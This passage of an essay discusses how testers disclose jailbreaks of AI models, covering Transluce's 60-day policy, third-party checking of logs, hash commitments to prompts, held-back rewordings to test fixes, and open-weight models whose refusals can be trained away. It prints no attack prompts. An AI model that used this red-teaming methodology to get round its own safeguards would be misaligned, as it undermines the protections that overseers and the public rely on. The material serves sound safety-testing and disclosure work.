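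Developers give themselves more freedom when reporting flaws in other companies' software than they give the biology testers. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* allows the company to tell government agencies, or even the public, without the vendor's consent in certain circumstances. Weapons advice is more dangerous to release than most software flaws, but a confidential report to a government agency carries little of that danger. There is therefore a strong case for letting the biology testers make such reports without the developer's consent in similar circumstances.

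### Transluce's 60-day limit

The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, addresses flaws that may have no fix. The policy, dated August 27, 2026, separates "security vulnerabilities" from "behavioral flaws". A security vulnerability has to be reproducible, clearly undesirable and likely to help malicious people cause harm soon, and a specific technical fix has to be feasible. Transluce includes universal jailbreaks in this group.

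The developer normally hears about a security vulnerability before the public does. For publicly available systems, Transluce will generally publish within 60 days of telling the developer. It will wait longer only if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. The 60 days start when Transluce notifies the developer, so a company can't delay publication by not replying. Under such a rule, the limit for Barton-Cooper's October 2025 report to SpaceXAI would have expired by the end of December.

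For behavioural flaws such as sycophancy or manipulation, Transluce decides case by case whether to give advance notice, based on whether a fix is likely and whether secrecy would help the public. If no fix is coming, waiting protects nobody, and publishing can help people choose a safer product.

This is a good answer to the complaint that embargoes need a discrete fix, but it doesn't clearly cover a universal jailbreak with no feasible fix. Transluce lists that as an example of a security vulnerability, even though it fails part of the definition. Transluce would have to use its judgement, and it can withhold details that would do more harm than good. The 60-day limit therefore sets a date for telling the public that a flaw exists, but doesn't guarantee the release of a working prompt. Transluce also admits that a binding agreement with a developer may prevent it from following the policy.

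### Ways to check a result without publishing the prompt

A tester can give the full log to a trusted third party, such as a government institute or a university laboratory, which can rerun the attack, read the outputs and publish its own count. The third party can read a sample instead of every output. If 5% of the logged successes were really failures, a random sample of 59 logged successes would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Outsiders learn that a named organisation checked the result, but they have to trust its competence and independence. To find attempts that the tester left out of the log, the third party would need the provider's records of the tester's account.

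Another option is to publish a hash of the prompt immediately and the prompt itself later. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different text with the same code. The tester publishes

$$c=H(r\,\|\,m)$$

where $H$ is the hash function, $m$ is the prompt, $r$ is a long random string, and $\|$ means that the two are joined together. Without $r$, someone who suspected that the prompt was a slight variation on a known jailbreak could hash thousands of candidates and look for a match. When the tester eventually releases $m$ and $r$, anyone can recalculate $c$ and confirm that the text hasn't changed since the hash appeared.

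Publishing a hash of the prompt establishes who had it and when, which gives researchers less reason to rush to publish the attack for credit. It doesn't show that the attack worked. Hashing the whole log, with the outputs, times and failed attempts, is better because the tester can't later remove failures without being detected. The tester could still invent entries, or publish hashes of twenty prompts and reveal only the one that succeeded, so a report should say how many hashes the tester published and what each one covers. If the prompt is too dangerous ever to release, only a trusted third party can check that it matches the hash.

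Testers can best deal with developers who block only the exact wording of a published attack by publishing the class of attack, and perhaps an example that is safe to share, while keeping other variants private. Transluce reserves the right to withhold some attack strings so that it can check whether a developer has fixed the broader problem.

The provider of a hosted model can see any variant a tester sends, so the tester can hold back a random selection to test a later fix. Suppose the March tester writes 40 rewordings, picks 20 at random and sends each of them ten times. Twelve succeed at least once. After the provider announces a fix, the tester sends the other 20, also ten times each, and only one succeeds. Because the split was random, the unsent rewordings would probably have done about as well in March. A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times,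 so the safeguards have improved against wordings the provider had never seen.

Even if all 20 had failed, up to about 14% of similar rewordings might still work. The second batch can be used for only one test, so a tester who plans several retests needs a fresh batch for each. If the tester published a hash of the full list and the random split in March, outsiders can verify that the variants weren't chosen afterwards. They still have to trust the reported results unless a third party reruns the tests.

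### Open weights

An embargo on a jailbreak of an open-weight model may have no natural end, because nobody can patch the copies that people have already downloaded. Transluce is especially willing to withhold dangerous details in this case. It may also notify the companies that host an affected model, which is sensible because many people use the model through those companies.

The benefit of publishing is also unusually large, because anyone with the prompt, the model files and the settings can repeat the test on the same system years later. The harm may be smaller than it seems, since people with the weights can also train the refusals away, as the makers of Dolphin did. If a version without refusals is already available, publishing another jailbreak adds little harm.

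That argument is weaker for a very large model, which few people can retrain, and for jailbreaks that also work on other models. A tester should therefore try the attack on current hosted models and on the developer's newest release before publishing it. If it works on any of them, the tester should give the developers of those models advance notice, even though the original model can't be repaired.

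For a dangerous jailbreak of an open model, the tester could publish the hash of the weights, the software settings, the class of attack and the number of successes, and give the prompt only to researchers a trusted third party has approved. Those researchers could repeat the test exactly on their own hardware without the developer's permission. Setting a fixed date to release the prompt makes less sense than for a hosted model, because old copies of the open model will be just as vulnerable on that date.
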